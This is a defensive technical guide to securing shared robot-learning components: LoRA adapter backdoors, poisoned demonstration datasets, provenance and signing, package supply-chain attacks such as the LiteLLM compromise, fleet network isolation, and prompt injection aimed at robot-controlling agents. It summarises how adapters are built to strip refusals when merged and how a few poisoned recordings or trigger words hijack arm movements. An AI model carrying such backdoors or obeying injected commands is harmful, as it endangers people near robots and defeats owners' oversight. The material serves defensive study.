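6. Save the images, instruction and joint positions from every failure, during testing and afterwards. If a failure has no obvious cause, recreate the scene and remove one object at a time until the arm works again.

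The last step is the owner's best chance of identifying an unknown trigger, because the failure has narrowed the search to one scene. If normal behaviour returns each time the same mug is removed, the owner should take the policy out of service and check the other robots that use the same base model. The cause might be a harmless confusion about mugs, but the owner can't safely assume so while the arm is running.

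## Checking adapters and shared training data

A sound base model can still become a dangerous policy when its owner changes it with adapters and recordings that strangers may have made. An adapter changes the weights directly, while a recording changes them through training, so they need different checks.

### How an adapter changes a model

Most adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network keeps most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

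W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, but their product has the same dimensions as W and can change every number in it.

Such small files are easy to share. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, counted over 3,000 adapters on Hugging Face for Meta's Llama models alone. No authority certifies them, and their makers often don't publish the training data. Adapters for the same base model are also easy to combine, because merging two of them is just addition:

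W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

### Why separate approvals don't cover the combination

Suppose one adapter changes a layer W₁ by D₁, and another changes the next layer, W₂, by D₂. Leaving out the nonlinear steps between layers, the combined network computes

(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂D₁ + D₂W₁ + D₂D₁

Testing the base model covers the first term, and testing each adapter alone covers the next two. The last term, D₂D₁, exists only when both adapters are loaded, so these tests cannot show its effect. Real networks have dozens of layers and nonlinear steps, which create many more such interactions.

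In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built two adapters that exploit this gap, one that writes in the style of Shakespeare and one that solves maths problems. Ding trained each adapter to do its task and refuse harmful requests when used alone, but trained the pair to comply with harmful requests when used together. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With both, it complied with 91% or 100%, depending on which classifier judged the answers. The attack works on ordinary requests, without a trigger.

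Merging either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter did not have this effect, so testing a suspect adapter with a few others would probably miss the problem. An attacker could still get people to merge the harmful pair by recommending on each adapter's page that they use both.

A hub with 10,000 adapters would have about 50 million pairs to test. A company's own list of approved adapters is easier to test. Five adapters give 26 combinations of two or more, but 20 give over a million, so the company should approve the specific combinations it will run.

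### A backdoor that survives merging

*Colluding LoRA* needs two malicious adapters, but LoRATK needs only one. The language models it targets contain attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to each other, and feed-forward layers, which process each part separately. The attacker trains a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers. If the victim's task adapter changes only the attention layers, the two adapters change different matrices, so merging leaves both intact.

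The original paper, *LoRATK* (2024), describes this risk for communities that share adapters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on two newer models. With Qwen3-4B, merging cut the refusal rate on 99 harmful prompts from 98–99% to 9–10%. Accuracy on an ordinary question-answering test fell by only about one percentage point, so a user who tested only that task would have noticed nothing. The Llama-3.2-3B result is much weaker evidence because that model refused only 0–2% of the prompts before the merge, which left the backdoor almost no refusals to remove.

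An attacker can make a backdoored adapter with few poisoned examples. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used 546 ordinary examples to train adapters that detect malicious prompts. Adding 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, but adding 25 made the trigger work every time, while accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 95%. For a larger model from the same family, 15 were enough.

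The backdoor also responded to phrases other than the exact trigger. Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which refers to an internet standard. The small Qwen model responded to references to any RFC, but rarely to similar references to ISO standards. A Llama model instead learned to respond to the first word, "per". A tester can therefore find some triggers without guessing the whole phrase, but has to try many kinds of words because different models respond to different parts of it.

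### How much of this applies to robots

All of these results come from language models that produce text. In the closest robot test, *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) put poisoned adapters into four language models that turned typed instructions into ROS 2 commands for a small car. The adapters were meant to make the car turn left whenever an instruction contained the phrase "robot car", whatever the user had asked for. This worked in 83% of trials on average, while the models handled over 93% of ordinary instructions correctly.

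The attack became reliable when the attackers poisoned the command itself. When they poisoned only the model's intermediate plan in words, the model usually still produced the correct command. A second language model that compared each command with the user's instruction cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but it raised the delay from under one second to 8–9 seconds, far too long for a moving vehicle to avoid an obstacle.

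The car's language model chose among simple commands, whereas a VLA produces the movements itself. Even harmless VLA adapters currently don't merge well, which hinders merging attacks. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used standard methods to merge policies trained on different LIBERO tasks, and the merged policies never succeeded. About 75% of the adapter values that mattered were useful for only one task, and the parts that produce movements had also grown too different to average. An owner who merged a malicious adapter this way would probably get a robot that didn't work and discard the merged policy.

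This protection may not last. Fu and colleagues redesigned the policy so that most of it could be merged, and the redesigned policy succeeded in 90% of trials on a real SO-101 arm. They did not test malicious adapters, and neither *Colluding LoRA* nor the LoRATK replication tested a VLA. It is therefore unknown whether a merging attack would work on the new design, but the argument about untested combinations applies to any network.

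An attacker can put a backdoor in a VLA by merging a poisoned adapter into its weights. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* trained one adapter on normal recordings and another on poisoned ones, then merged both into the policy's weights. Someone who downloads the merged policy sees no separate adapter to inspect or remove.

### How a few recordings can plant a movement

Suppose a cup is on the table in only five of 500 recordings, and in all five the arm takes the cup instead of the object named in the instruction. A model trained on these recordings could learn to take the cup whenever it sees one, because no recording shows the arm leaving the cup alone.

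*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tested this on four VLAs and the four LIBERO suites, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. It measured how often the arm completed the attacker's task, such as putting the cup on a plate, and how often it failed the original task. The averages below are for runs with the trigger object in view.

| Training | Attacker's task completed | Original task failed |
|---|---|---|
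| Clean recordings only | 0% | 13% |
| GoBA, with clean and poisoned recordings mixed | 13% | 80% |
| The study's own method | 78% | 93% |

The 78% figure overstates what a stranger could do by uploading a few recordings. The method first adjusts the trigger's texture, size and position to suit the model, then trains on the clean and poisoned recordings in separate adapters. A contributor to a shared dataset doesn't control the owner's training, so the GoBA row is a better guide. On one suite, the GoBA arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but in about half the runs it failed between lifting the object and releasing it. A contributor could therefore disrupt the robot fairly easily, but making the robot finish a chosen task would be much harder. Adjusting the trigger on the public base model beforehand might improve the contributor's chances.

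The researchers also trained π0.5 for a real AgileX PiPER arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned recordings for each of four tasks. With a blue cup in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials. A policy trained only on clean recordings succeeded in 50, a difference too small for any reasonable acceptance test to detect.

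In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) changed only the training data. They trained SmolVLA to place a Lego brick with an SO-101 arm, using 320 clean recordings and up to three poisoned ones. They made each poisoned recording by repeating the first camera image for the whole episode, putting the word "!Imperio" before the instruction and replacing every movement with one fixed arm position. This required no robot or new filming.

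| Poisoned recordings | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

The first row shows that the strange word already confused the clean policy, which succeeded in only 25 of 90 trials (27.8%). The poisoning accounts for the further drop to zero. The result for a single poisoned recording is less certain, because the researchers trained only one policy of each kind and some of the difference could be chance. With three poisoned recordings, however, the arm moved to the planted position, which confusion alone would not explain.

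Other attacks have failed with similar shares of poisoned data. Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced an attack called SilentDrift on two SO-100 datasets, poisoning 2% of the demonstrations as its inventors had done, and it never succeeded. The share of poisoned data alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Bühler and Schutera estimate that poisoning 1% of the community data used to train SmolVLA would take about 230 episodes, but nobody has shown that the attack works at that scale.

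### Faults that nobody planted

Shared recordings also contain ordinary mistakes. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes pretraining on 481 community datasets, which included noisy demonstrations and inconsistent camera names. If one contributor gives the overhead camera the same name that another gives the wrist camera, a program that relies on the names will mix up the two views. The developers also used a model to write short new task descriptions. This makes the wording more consistent, but if the model confuses left and right, it can repeat the mistake across hundreds of datasets.

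Calibration errors are harder to see because the video looks normal. Some policies need an exact record of where the camera was relative to the arm. If the recorded camera angle is wrong by 2 degrees, a point half a metre away appears about 1.7 centimetres from its true position, which is enough for a gripper to miss a small cube.

*Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) describes a project to recalculate camera positions for 16 existing datasets with about 97,000 episodes. The software sometimes failed to track the arm or separate it from the background, so people had to correct its starting points and outlines. Without these corrections, the project could have added new errors to all 16 datasets.

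A fault in a popular dataset is much more serious than one in a hobbyist's dataset. Cadene and colleagues found that academic benchmarks are the most downloaded datasets in LeRobot's format. If a benchmark has a fault, anyone who has already copied it into a larger collection will still have the faulty version after the publisher corrects it.

### What adapter checks can find

The quickest check examines only an adapter's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its changes, then trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier correctly sorted all 100 test adapters for each of three small language models, without needing a trigger or running the adapters.

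A robot builder would have trouble repeating this because the classifier needs hundreds of labelled adapters for the same base model, and few VLAs are likely to have that many. The classifier also uses only the attention weights of one layer, so it could not detect a LoRATK adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers. The researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the check. Lelle's weight check separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on a related model with 7 billion it scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

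Lelle's behavioural check transferred better. It runs the adapted model with many different phrases and looks for any that change its answers unusually often. The check separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly when the phrases included words close to the trigger, and without those words it still caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. But some of those backdoors responded to a wide range of phrases, and one built on a different trigger responded to a much narrower range and would be easier to miss. For a robot, the check also has to cover objects and starting poses, which take longer to test than phrases.

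In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to repair a suspect adapter rather than detect it. Their method compares how the base model and the adapted model respond internally to harmful and harmless prompts, and pushes the adapted model back towards the base model's tendency to refuse while it runs. On three language models, the average attack success rate fell from 74–78% to 39–50%, and accuracy on maths problems fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data hardly helped. The method is useful for a language model that plans a robot's work, although an adapter whose trigger still works 39% of the time isn't safe to install. LoRA-Patch is of little use for a policy that outputs joint movements, because such a policy normally has no refusals to restore.

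### What dataset review can find

*MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a large-scale review that started with 1,222 public LeRobot datasets from 377 users. Its developers removed datasets with missing or corrupt values, recordings of policy tests, and material with unsuitable licences or formats. They then used TOPReward to score three episodes from each remaining dataset, and kept those with a high enough average score.

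This filter is sensible for removing poor demonstrations, as intended, but it would be weak against poisoning. If three of 320 episodes are poisoned, as in Bühler and Schutera's test, a random sample of three misses all of them 97% of the time. A reviewer would need to sample about 200 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned episode. Each episode lasts 15 seconds, so watching all 320 would take only 80 minutes. The community data behind SmolVLA contains 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours at 30 frames per second, so a reviewer of that data needs software to flag suspicious episodes first.

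Software would easily find Bühler and Schutera's recordings, because the image never changes and the commanded position is the same throughout. More careful attacks leave fewer signs:

- *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes altering one part of a real demonstration so that the task fails, while keeping the motion physically possible. A check for impossible movements would miss this.
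- *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports success with 2.31% of the data poisoned, by adding a small patch to the images and leaving the recorded actions unchanged. A reviewer who looked only at the movements would find nothing wrong.
- *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a slight change in the arm's starting pose as the trigger, so the video shows no unusual object.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
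|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting weights | Many labelled adapters for the same base model | Backdoors similar to the labelled examples | Changes in parts it doesn't measure, and probably attackers who know the method |
| Probing behaviour | The complete model and a broad list of possible triggers | Ordinary faults, and triggers close to those on the list | Unfamiliar triggers, and adapters missing from the tested combination |
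| LoRA-Patch | A trusted base model, some task data, and harmful and harmless prompts | About a third to a half of triggered harmful answers | Planted robot movements |
| Dataset review | The original recordings and time to examine them | Frozen images, wrong labels, visible triggers, bad calibration | Subtle changes, and any data the publisher withholds |

### An acceptance procedure

For the SO-101 or a similar robot, the owner could accept adapters and recordings as follows:

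1. List the base model, every adapter and the strength of each adapter in the merge. Approve this list as a single unit.
2. Read each adapter's configuration file to see which layers it changes. Prefer adapters whose makers publish the training recordings. If the recordings aren't available, consider training a new adapter from reviewed data.
3. Run the same tests for inherited faults on the base model, on each adapter alone and on the full combination, with the motors at low speed. Reject the combination if it does something harmful that none of its parts did alone.
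4. Check every recording automatically. Look for frozen images, commands that don't match the arm's measured motion, rare words in instructions, unusual starting poses and objects that appear in only a few episodes.
5. Watch every episode that the software flags. If the dataset is small, watch all of it. Compare each instruction with what the arm does.
6. For each camera, use the recorded calibration to mark the gripper's expected position on several images. If the mark isn't on the gripper, correct the calibration or leave the recordings out.
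7. Train first on the recordings that passed, then add new contributors' data in separate batches and repeat the tests after each batch. If the policy gets worse, the latest batch is the first place to look.
8. Repeat the third step whenever an adapter, its strength or the base model changes.

Keeping separate copies of the base model and each adapter also helps the owner trace faults, even if the robot runs a merged version. If the arm later starts reaching for the wrong object, the owner can remove one adapter at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues with all the adapters removed, the base model or the control software is a more likely cause.

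## Recording and verifying where each component came from

Tracing a fault to one adapter or recording is possible only if the owner knows exactly which files the robot was running. The owner therefore needs provenance, a verifiable record of who made each component, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since. Few programs check it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such check in any of the common patterns for loading flagged models. The procedure has five steps:

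1. Fix the exact version of every package and the exact commit of every model and dataset.
2. Record a hash of every file, and check it at each installation.
3. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one, and confirm that it belongs to the publisher you expect.
4. Keep a copy of the checked files on a company server, and install robots only from there.
5. List everything in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components with their versions and origins.

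Several attacks on popular packages since 2024 show which of these steps would have helped.

### Exact versions

An install command that names a package without a version installs the newest version. On 24 March 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM, a Python library for sending requests to AI services, contained malware that stole passwords and keys. A group called TeamPCP had uploaded two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the releases. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40–50% of all installations had no fixed version.

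LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) reports another count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. This rate is higher than in PyPI's figures, so it would raise the share without a fixed version.

If the owner fixes the versions of only the packages they chose, the versions of indirect dependencies can still change. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed its malicious releases. A lock file fixes the versions of indirect dependencies too and records a hash of each package. Tools such as uv and recent versions of pip can create one. The older command "pip freeze" records versions without hashes, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lock file.

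Running "pip install lerobot" doesn't use LeRobot's lock file, so the owner should create a lock file for the whole robot and install from that.

As with EnvHub, fixing a tag is weaker than fixing a commit. TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers released a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 on 19 March and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of the GitHub tool that runs Trivy to their own code. Fixing one of those tags would not have stopped a project from running the malicious code, but fixing a commit would have. LiteLLM's build process had fixed neither and installed the newest Trivy without checking a hash, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (2026).

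### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a gigabyte-sized model changes the hash completely, and nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An owner who records the hash of a reviewed file can therefore detect any later change.

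A version number is weaker evidence than a hash. Until July 2026, PyPI accepted new files for old releases, so an attacker with a stolen publishing password could have added a malicious file to a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and it knew of no attack that had used this method. Even before the change, an installer that checked files against hashes in a lock file would have rejected the malicious file.

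However, a hash doesn't show whether the original file was safe. If someone had created a lock file during the LiteLLM attack, it would have recorded the malware's hash, and the malware would have passed every later hash check. After the attack, LiteLLM published hashes of its clean releases and compared the contents of each with the source code on GitHub. The comparison was important because the attackers had uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, while the source code remained clean.

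Google's OSS Rebuild automates a similar comparison by rebuilding popular packages from their source code and checking the results against the published files. In July 2025, Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in its records.

### How a signature on a model works

Model signatures use a private and a public key, as SROS2 certificates do. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes with the private key. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the public key. This detects a change to any signed file, including those for the processors that scale a policy's movements.

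The user also has to know whose key it is. An attacker who takes over a model's page can replace the model, the signature and the public key together, and the new files will still pass the signature check.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties signatures to accounts instead of long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that names the account and records the signature in a public log. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command to verify a model requires the user to enter the expected account and identity provider. The user should get these from the publisher's website or an earlier release, because an attacker could put their own account name on the model's page.

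The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a common way to sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The method works with models of any format or size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or an ordinary key pair. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) describes an extension to datasets and other files, which would suit robot recordings.

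NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue is adopting the standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project. Many users still rely on weaker evidence. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, the most common way to verify a base model was to read the hub's labels, many of which the uploader writes; 60% of publishers and 40% of users did this.

If a policy has no signature, the owner can still review it, pin it to a specific commit and sign the company's copy. The robot can then refuse any policy without the company's signature. This prevents anyone from changing the policy unnoticed between approval and installation, but it doesn't prove who made the original.

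### Valid signatures on malicious packages

PyPI has a related system called attestations, which are signed statements of which source repository and build process produced a package. The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, tested this system in two ways.

For the first two malicious releases, the attackers planted code in a cache that the official build process used. The process built and signed the packages as usual, so their attestations were valid. The company's chief executive said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's signing. Socket reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the system, disputed this. The attestations correctly recorded that the packages came from the official build. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) adds that the attestations helped investigators, who knew at once to look in the source code and the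 build process.

The attackers uploaded the other two releases with an old password-like token that Ultralytics had not revoked. Neither release had attestations, so an installer that required attestations would have rejected both.

LiteLLM had much stronger protection by the time of a second attack on 21 October 2026. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it signed its container images and had tied its publishing account to one office laptop. But the attacker had stolen three engineers' GitHub credentials and used them to switch off a protection, approve the release and delete records. The attacker also made the build use source from the repository "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

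A signature check alone would have accepted this release. However, the container image's build record named the false repository, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A program that compared the full repository name with the expected one would have rejected the image, though a person could easily overlook the hyphen.

| Attack | Version and hash fixed beforehand | Signature or attestation check | Three-day wait |
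|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first two releases | Stops it | Accepts the malware | Stops it |
| Ultralytics, last two releases | Stops it | Stops it, because the attestations are missing | Stops it |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Stops it with a commit, but not with a tag | Doubtful, because the attackers used the project's own release account | Stops the new release, but may not stop changed tags |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it | Little help, because LiteLLM adopted PyPI's newer publishing system only afterwards | Stops it |
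| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stops it | Stops the container image only if the check includes the repository's exact name | Stops the Python package, but not an image fetched as "latest" |

The second column looks best partly because it assumes the owner had already chosen a clean version and did not update during the attack. Every owner has to update eventually, and using a fixed version does not help them decide whether the next one is safe.

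An internal copy also keeps a component available when the public source blocks it. During the March attack, PyPI blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the clean ones, so a company without its own copy could not have reinstalled LiteLLM on its robots from PyPI. But the company's server then becomes a shared failure point, because anyone who can change its files can affect the whole fleet. Few people should have permission to add files, and the signing key should be on another machine.

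### How long to wait before updating

Many attacks on popular packages are discovered quickly. The malicious LiteLLM release in October was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Ultralytics releases were available for over 12 hours. An owner who waited three days before installing any new release would have avoided both.

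Both uv and pip can enforce such a delay automatically. A security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Supply-chain attack against open source projects could have big impact* recommends waiting at least a week. The package managers Willison lists as having this feature handle Python and JavaScript, so ROS packages from apt need another method. The company can copy new ROS packages to its server and release them to the robots a week later.

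If everyone waited before installing new releases, malware might take longer to find. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM in March, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Security researchers also scan new packages, so detection doesn't depend entirely on early users. Malware that stays inactive for a week would be a greater problem. In October, one part of the LiteLLM malware repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for further instructions, and that file was still empty when researchers looked. If the attacker had left out the part that stole passwords immediately, the release might have gone undetected through a longer wait.

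Waiting also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that could let an attacker insert commands into database queries. Users who had stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but still had this flaw.

Companies often take a long time to fix such flaws. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites a study in which fixing half of the known flaws in third-party components took 358 days. Attackers can now move much faster. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack before users have upgraded, and it plans to distribute fixes for its most serious flaws privately first.

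A sensible rule is to wait a week before installing ordinary updates but make an exception for security fixes. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate do this by default. The exception should require a published security advisory, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the release notes of a malicious update. A robot's owner should also check whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. The owner should test the fix the same day if the flaw is in a network service that the robot exposes, but updating the robot can wait if the flaw is in a training tool that isn't installed on it.

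### A manifest for one robot arm

Suppose the owner of the SO-101 runs MolmoAct2, a policy that Hugging Face offers ready-made for this arm. The owner adds a stranger's adapter and uses ROS 2 to share the camera with other programs. The manifest, which is the bill of materials for this one arm, would have at least these entries:

| Component | What to record | What public metadata provides | What the owner has to find out |
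|---|---|---|---|
| Middleware: ROS 2 Lyrical Luth | Version and hash of every package | Both, for packages from apt | The origin of any other ROS package |
| Toolkit: LeRobot 0.6.0 | The complete lock file | Versions and hashes from PyPI | Commits of plug-ins from Git |
| Base model: MolmoAct2-SO100_101-LeRobot | Commit, file hashes, parent models, training data | Commit and hashes, plus any ancestry the publisher declared | The rest of its ancestry |
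| Adapter | Commit, file hashes, strength, exact base model | Commit, hashes and usually the base model's name | The base model's commit and the training recordings |
| Dataset | Commit, file hashes, recording setup, source of the labels | Commit, hashes and task descriptions | Who recorded it, camera positions, any model that wrote labels |
| Container image | Its hash, called a digest, and its source | The digest, and the source if there is a build record | What an undocumented image contains |
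| Calibration file | Hash, date, the arm's serial number | Nothing | Everything |

Public metadata identifies the files well but often includes little information about how they were made. The owner also has to use the manifest's entries in the robot's start-up commands. Hugging Face's example commands for LeRobot name policies and datasets without a commit, so copying one into a start-up script would leave the version unspecified.

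The calibration file is easy to forget because nobody downloads it. Hugging Face built a calibration correction into this version of MolmoAct2, so recalibrating the arm may change how it moves even though every downloaded file still has the right hash. After recalibration, the manifest needs a new entry and the arm needs another movement test.

To check that the procedure works, the owner can try three exercises on a test machine:

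- Change one character in the policy's configuration file. The installer should refuse the policy. If it accepts it, it is probably checking only the weights.
- Sign a harmless model with a different account. The installer should reject it, even though the signature is mathematically valid.
- Pick a minor Python package and list every robot that has it. If this takes more than a few minutes, the owner will struggle to respond to an attack like the one on LiteLLM.

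### What publishers document and what users need

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for bills of materials. Both can describe AI models and datasets as well as code, and can include the calibration file as an ordinary file with a hash. Government guidance is moving towards the same basic record. In an August 2025 draft, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a hash to the minimum information for each software component. Some laws require a bill of materials, but it is useful even when not legally required.

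The formats can't supply facts that a publisher never recorded. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22% of publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models, and time pressure was the most common reason for gaps. Publishers and users also gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belonged. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README file, while 42% of users expected them in a configuration file, where software could read them more easily.

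Part of this disagreement may come from terminology, because the survey treated the README and the "model card" as different places, but on Hugging Face the model card is the README file. The difference over training settings is more serious, because a tool that automatically builds a manifest may not find settings described only in prose.

Neither publishers nor users were enthusiastic about formal bills of materials. When Ajibode and colleagues asked which measures would meet resistance, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of users named mandatory use of SPDX 3.0's AI profile. Publishers objected to the work of tracing every source, and users doubted that automatic tools would be accurate. One user said that such a tool crashed on unusual data types.

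Ajibode and colleagues recommend recording provenance automatically during training. The robot's owner can do this for their own adapters with a training script that saves the base model's commit, the dataset's commit, the lock file and the settings beside the new weights. For a stranger's adapter, the owner can ask the publisher for the missing information. If the publisher doesn't answer, the owner should write "unknown" in the manifest, because an empty field could also mean nobody checked.

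## Limiting what a compromised component can do

Signatures and tests don't catch every compromised component. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious October release, and a backdoor with a rare trigger can easily go undetected in 300 trials. A careful owner therefore also assumes that one component is already compromised, and designs the robot to limit the damage that component can do.

Suppose AI agents control a workshop's ten SO-101 arms through AWS's Strands Robots, and a camera plug-in on arm 4 contains malware. The owner has to stop the malware from moving arm 4 dangerously and from reaching the other nine.

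### Processes, containers and secrets

A plug-in that runs under the same user account as the motor driver can write directly to the motors' USB port and bypass every check in the higher-level software. The owner should run the two as separate processes under separate accounts, and give only the driver's account access to the port. Separating them takes extra work in LeRobot, which loads plug-ins into its own process. The simplest first step is to install as few plug-ins as possible on the computer that controls the motors and run the policy on a different computer.

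A container also separates programs, but only if its settings are strict. A container with access to the host's whole disk, or to the socket that controls Docker, can take over the host. Strands Labs blocks both in the container that runs NVIDIA's GR00T policy. An AI agent can start this container but can't choose its image, connect host folders to it or change its start-up command. The container still has network access, so Strands Labs recommends using an isolated network where practical and shutting the container down after use.

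The malware can also use any password or key that its account can read. A Hugging Face token with write access would let it replace the company's policy on the hub, and the other nine arms might then download the replacement. An arm that only runs a public policy needs no token. The calibration files should be read-only for everything except the calibration program, because they determine how commands move the joints.

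### Separate networks, for closed products too

The robots should have their own network, with a firewall that admits only the computers that need to reach them. Proprietary controllers need the same protection. Universal Robots' factory arms run the company's own control software, PolyScope 5, which includes the Dashboard Server, an interface for controlling the robot over a network. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in this server with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The server passed text from the network to the operating system without neutralising special characters, so anyone who could reach its port could run commands on the controller without a password.

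Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and knew of no attacks when it published the advisory in May 2026. An attack was possible only if the Dashboard Server was on and the attacker could reach its port. Customers who couldn't update immediately could therefore protect themselves by putting the robot behind a firewall, switching the server off, or allowing only trusted computers to connect. An owner would take the same steps for a flaw in an open-source server.

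The advisory warns of a compromised controller but doesn't discuss whether an attacker could also change the arm's speed and force limits. Until the manufacturer clarifies this, the owner should not assume that limits set through PolyScope would remain in place during such an attack.

### One certificate for the whole fleet

The arms in the workshop may also need to communicate with each other. Strands Robots has a mesh, a network in which robots and AI agents find each other and exchange commands. In the example in Strands Labs' *Multi-robot mesh*, one robot discovers another within about a second and sends it the instruction "pick up the cube". That page describes every robot as joining the mesh automatically, but Strands Agents' newer *Robots working together* describes the mesh as off by default, so the owner should check which applies to the installed version.

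The example scripts run the mesh without authentication, so any device on the same network can command the robots. For production, Strands Labs requires mutual TLS, in which both sides of each connection prove their identity with certificates from the company's certificate authority. Mutual TLS is the default unless someone chooses a development setting.

A certificate identifies a connecting device but does not determine what that device may do. The mesh's built-in access list allows any device with a valid certificate to read and send anything. If the malware copies arm 4's certificate, it can read all ten camera feeds and command all ten arms.

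To prevent this, the owner has to supply a stricter list that ties each certificate to particular topics. Arm 4 could then publish its own camera images and receive its own commands, but not send commands to arm 5. SROS2's permission files serve the same purpose in ROS 2. Zenoh, the protocol beneath the mesh, has no standard way to distribute such a list. The Zenoh specification leaves each node to enforce its own rules, so the owner has to install the list on every internet-facing router as well as on the robots.

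Strands Robots logs a warning at the start of each session if the access control list is missing. A setting called STRANDS_MESH_ACCEPT_PERMISSIVE_ACL silences the warning without making the mesh any safer.

Strands Labs' *Device Connect* describes a newer networking layer, now the recommended one, that has its own lists of approved callers. These lists allow everyone by default. Without certificates, they are only advisory, because a caller can claim any name.

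Without an access list, one user's credentials can expose other users' robots. In 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, so he connected to DJI's server using the vacuum's access token. According to DroneXL (2026), the server gave him access to roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera video and floor plans of people's homes. DJI had encrypted the connections but hadn't restricted which topics each user could read. Azdoufal's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI's first patch, on 8 February, missed some servers, and a second followed two days later.

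### Text that gives orders to an AI agent

A language model that operates robots can mistake text it reads for instructions. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding commands in material the model will process. Strands Labs lists several places where such text could enter, including model descriptions on the hub, dataset metadata, messages from other robots and writing visible to a camera. An agent that is only comparing policies could read a description containing a command to move every arm. A malware scan would not detect the command because the description contains no code.

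Strands Labs considers it most effective to give the agent only the tools its task requires. An agent that compares policies doesn't need the tool that sends commands over the mesh. If an agent does need this tool, each request goes through three checks:

1. **A rate limit.** The agent can request 3 emergency stops, 10 broadcasts to the whole fleet and 30 commands to individual robots per minute.
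2. **Validation.** The software rejects requests with, for example, an excessive duration or a model from an unapproved organisation.
3. **Human approval.** The agent pauses until an operator answers "yes" or "approve". Any other answer, including none, counts as a refusal.

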